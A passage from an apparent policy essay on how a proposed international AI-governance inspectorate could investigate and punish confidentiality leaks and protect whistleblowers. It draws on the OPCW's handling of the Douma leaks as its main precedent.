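Those repairs start with new encryption keys, replacement staff and a change to whatever rule failed. They should also include help for anyone the leak has harmed. The annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention says that the OPCW is not liable for breaches of confidentiality by its staff. An AI agreement should not copy this clause. An engineer who had to flee because of a leak by an inspectorate employee should be able to claim from a fund that member states have already paid into.

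### Who investigates, and what they can prove

At the OPCW, the director-general opens an investigation, directs it, reports on it and chooses the punishment, though he may delegate the detailed work to a senior official. This is quick, but it puts one person in charge of every stage, even when the leaked papers embarrass his own management. In a triage unit, the review panel should open the case and appoint outside investigators from a list agreed in advance. None should be a national of the suspect's home state or of a state named in the reports she saw.

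The OPCW also has a Commission for the Settlement of Disputes Related to Confidentiality, usually called the Confidentiality Commission. Member states nominate candidates, and the conference of all members appoints 20, four from each of five regions. The commission handles disputes between a state and the organisation over a breach, and disputes between two states that choose to use it. It tries mediation first. If that fails, it writes a report with recommendations, which are binding only when the dispute is between two states that agreed beforehand to accept its ruling.

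That might calm a quarrel between governments over a leaked factory plan. It would help little after a leak from a triage unit, because an exposed reporter has no right to bring a case, and the government that obtained her name could ignore the recommendations.

Any punishment also has to survive an appeal. The tribunal that hears staff complaints against the OPCW requires an employer to prove misconduct beyond reasonable doubt before punishing staff, according to Kluwer Patent Blog (2018). A canary result that implies a 6% or even an 18% chance that a reader is guilty falls far short of this standard. It could still justify moving her to other work at full pay, if the inspectorate treats the move as a precaution and her contract allows it.

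The accused must also be able to see all the evidence behind the decision (Fishman, 2021, *When the Exception Becomes the Rule*). In harassment cases the tribunal has had to balance this right against witnesses' confidentiality. An inspectorate could ask for similar treatment, but it would be safer to build its case from logs, payments and marked copies, and leave out anything a reporter has said. Otherwise it might have to reveal more about the reporter to the accused.

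### Immunity and a home state that shelters the suspect

Officials of international organisations usually have immunity from prosecution for what they do in their jobs. This prevents a government from arresting an inspector over a finding, but it also protects an official who sells secrets. The OPCW's director-general may waive the immunity of present and former staff after a serious breach, once he has established who was responsible and that damage resulted. A member state then has to bring the prosecution, because the OPCW has no criminal court.

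The OPCW can discipline serving staff itself. It can also censure former staff in writing, bar them from working there again, or take away financial entitlements such as money from its provident fund. A reader who broke the terms of her paid cooling-off period could also lose up to 1.6 years' pay, which might deter a careless person but not one whom a government would reimburse.

None of this works against a spy who has gone home. Many countries refuse to extradite their own citizens, and a government that ordered the leak will not punish the person who carried it out. An AI agreement could oblige members to make it a crime to expose a reporter, and to extradite or prosecute anyone accused of it. The OPCW's rules already call for a state to take legal action after a waiver of immunity, but only "to the extent possible". The best chance to act is before the suspect leaves the host state, so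 the host should have a suitable criminal law from the start, and the panel should be able to waive immunity within a day. The head of the inspectorate should not hold this power alone, because the suspect's government could pressure her to delay.

If a government ran the spy, the inspectorate could also penalize that government, for instance by suspending its right to nominate staff. But under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, either founding power could veto such a penalty against itself. Publishing the panel's findings may be the only sanction that no member can veto.

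### The OPCW's inquiry into the Douma leaks

The best-documented leak inquiry at an arms inspectorate concerned the OPCW's investigation of an attack on the Syrian town of Douma on 7 April 2018, which killed dozens of people. In March 2019 the OPCW reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. In May an internal engineering paper appeared on the website of a group of academics who doubted that the attack was real. According to the paper, someone had more likely placed two gas cylinders at the scene by hand than dropped them from the air, which would suggest that rebels had staged the attack.

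The inquiry ran from July 2019 to February 2020. Melono (2020) told governments in *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General at the Briefing* that she had led it with the help of two outside investigators. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), they interviewed 29 people and examined emails and other electronic records. The report refers to its two subjects as Inspectors A and B. Both had left the OPCW by then, and their names, Ian Henderson and Brendan Whelan, were already public.

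Henderson had written the engineering paper. The inquiry found that he had hired university professors to help him after his team leader told him not to contact outsiders. It also found that he had given them a USB drive containing material with the OPCW's highest classification. He had also shown the paper to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it. Whelan, a chemist and the main author of an early draft of the Douma report, kept discussing highly classified details with staff after his contract ended. The OPCW judged both men's breaches deliberate and serious.

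But the inquiry could not establish who had passed the paper to the website. Neither man gave evidence, and Henderson would not say which colleagues had seen the paper. An access log helps investigators only if people open the document through the system. If the author shows it around by hand, investigators have to rely on him to say who saw it. A triage unit with five readers might have the same trouble if one of them discussed a case over lunch.

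The inspectors give a different account. Whelan (2026), an article for The Grayzone, a website hostile to the official account of Douma, says that the final report left out the opinion of German toxicologists who had ruled out chlorine as the cause of the deaths. Whelan wrote to the director-general, Fernando Arias, in March 2019 and received no reply. He then asked for a private meeting and offered to fly to the Netherlands. Arias answered in June and reminded him of his secrecy agreement. In August Whelan emailed two former colleagues, who forwarded the message to Arias's chief of staff. The reply, which Whelan saw only because the OPCW later gave it to the tribunal, told them "to not engage with this person". He learned the same day that he was a suspect.

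According to Maté (2026), a Grayzone journalist who supports the inspectors, the OPCW argued at the tribunal that Whelan's letters to Arias were themselves improper because they contained highly classified information from the toxicologists. A panel sympathetic to the inspectors had already complained in the Courage Foundation's *Analytical Points* (2019) that the OPCW was preventing the inspectors from raising legitimate concerns.

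The OPCW replied that both men had seen only part of the evidence. Its team did most of the analysis in the seven months before the final report, after Whelan had left and Henderson had stopped helping. Whelan had also agreed in writing to the interim report. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them* (2026), which is strongly critical of the inspectors, adds that the final report dealt with most of the material they accused the OPCW of suppressing. In 2023 a separate OPCW team blamed the attack on at least one Syrian air force helicopter.

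Whelan challenged his punishment and won. The tribunal awarded him €20,000 in damages, much less than the €350,000 he had first sought. It found that the OPCW had not properly informed him of the charges, according to Almassian's *Whistleblower Vindicated*, a podcast page that takes Whelan's side. The tribunal did not decide what had happened in Douma, so supporters who treat the ruling as proof that the attack was faked are mistaken. But the OPCW did not handle the case well. It lost on a basic point of fairness despite having seven months, outside investigators and dozens of witnesses.

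The dispute was also useful to governments. In January 2020 Henderson addressed a UN meeting convened by Russia, Syria's ally. The transcript, *Statement by Ian Henderson* (Henderson, 2020), records him saying that he had received his invitation from a Chinese diplomat and was not a whistleblower. In April Syria, the accused state, sent the OPCW a list of questions about the leak inquiry and asked it to publish them on its website (Permanent Mission of the Syrian Arab Republic to the OPCW, *Note Verbal*, 2020). A state accused in an insider's report would probably do the same to a triage unit, and honest answers about who had seen what could help the state find the insider.

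In response, the OPCW introduced compulsory confidentiality training, with a yearly declaration by all staff, and began reviewing its rules. Training might stop a careless employee, but it would not have stopped Henderson or Whelan, who knew the rules and believed that their managers were hiding something.

### A safe channel for the unit's own staff

The inspectorate should treat a reader who gives a reporter's name to a government very differently from one who reveals that her manager is suppressing true reports, though both break confidentiality. It should consider whether the disclosure could help someone identify a reporter, and whether the reader had a safer way to raise the matter. A reader who sends a raw report to a newspaper endangers the report's author, even if her motives are good. If she tells the newspaper only that managers closed nine sound cases in a month, she may embarrass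 the inspectorate but probably exposes nobody.

Honest staff need somewhere to raise concerns internally before they consider going outside. At the UN, Emma Reilly complained internally for years to little effect. Francesco Zambon, a WHO official, said that a senior colleague had pressed him to change a date in a report on Italy's response to COVID-19. The WHO withdrew the report in 2020. Zambon later lost his case at the same tribunal that went on to rule for Whelan. In GlobaLeaks' *Public Statement on ILOAT Judgement in the case of Dr Franscesco Zambon* (2025), Transparency International and five other groups said they were deeply concerned and disappointed by his loss.

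In a triage unit, staff complaints would naturally go to the review panel, which would already hear complaints about suppressed cases. Staff would need to give it only a case number and an explanation. The rules should say that telling the panel is never a breach, even if the complaint includes the most secret details. Former staff should have the same right, since people often speak up only after leaving, as Whelan did in his letters to Arias. The panel should have to answer in writing within a fixed time, perhaps 60 days, and should be able to reverse a dismissal or transfer that looks like retaliation.

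Readers need a simpler way to disagree about evidence. A reader who thinks her colleagues have misjudged a report should be able to attach a dissenting opinion, and whoever decides on an inspection should have to see it. In the Douma case, this would have shown the toxicologists' opinion, and the reasons for leaving it out, to the people responsible for the public report. It would not have settled the argument, because the inspectors believed that the report itself was misleading.

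Governments help choose the panel, so it may itself be compromised. A complaint against one of its members should go to a second body, such as a retired ombudsman elected by the staff. If neither body answers in time, a member of staff should be able to speak publicly about how the inspectorate works without losing her job, as long as she reveals nothing about any reporter, laboratory or country. A hostile government could have an agent on the staff use this right to smear the unit. That risk is more acceptable than leaving honest readers no way to stop a cover-up except by leaking a file.
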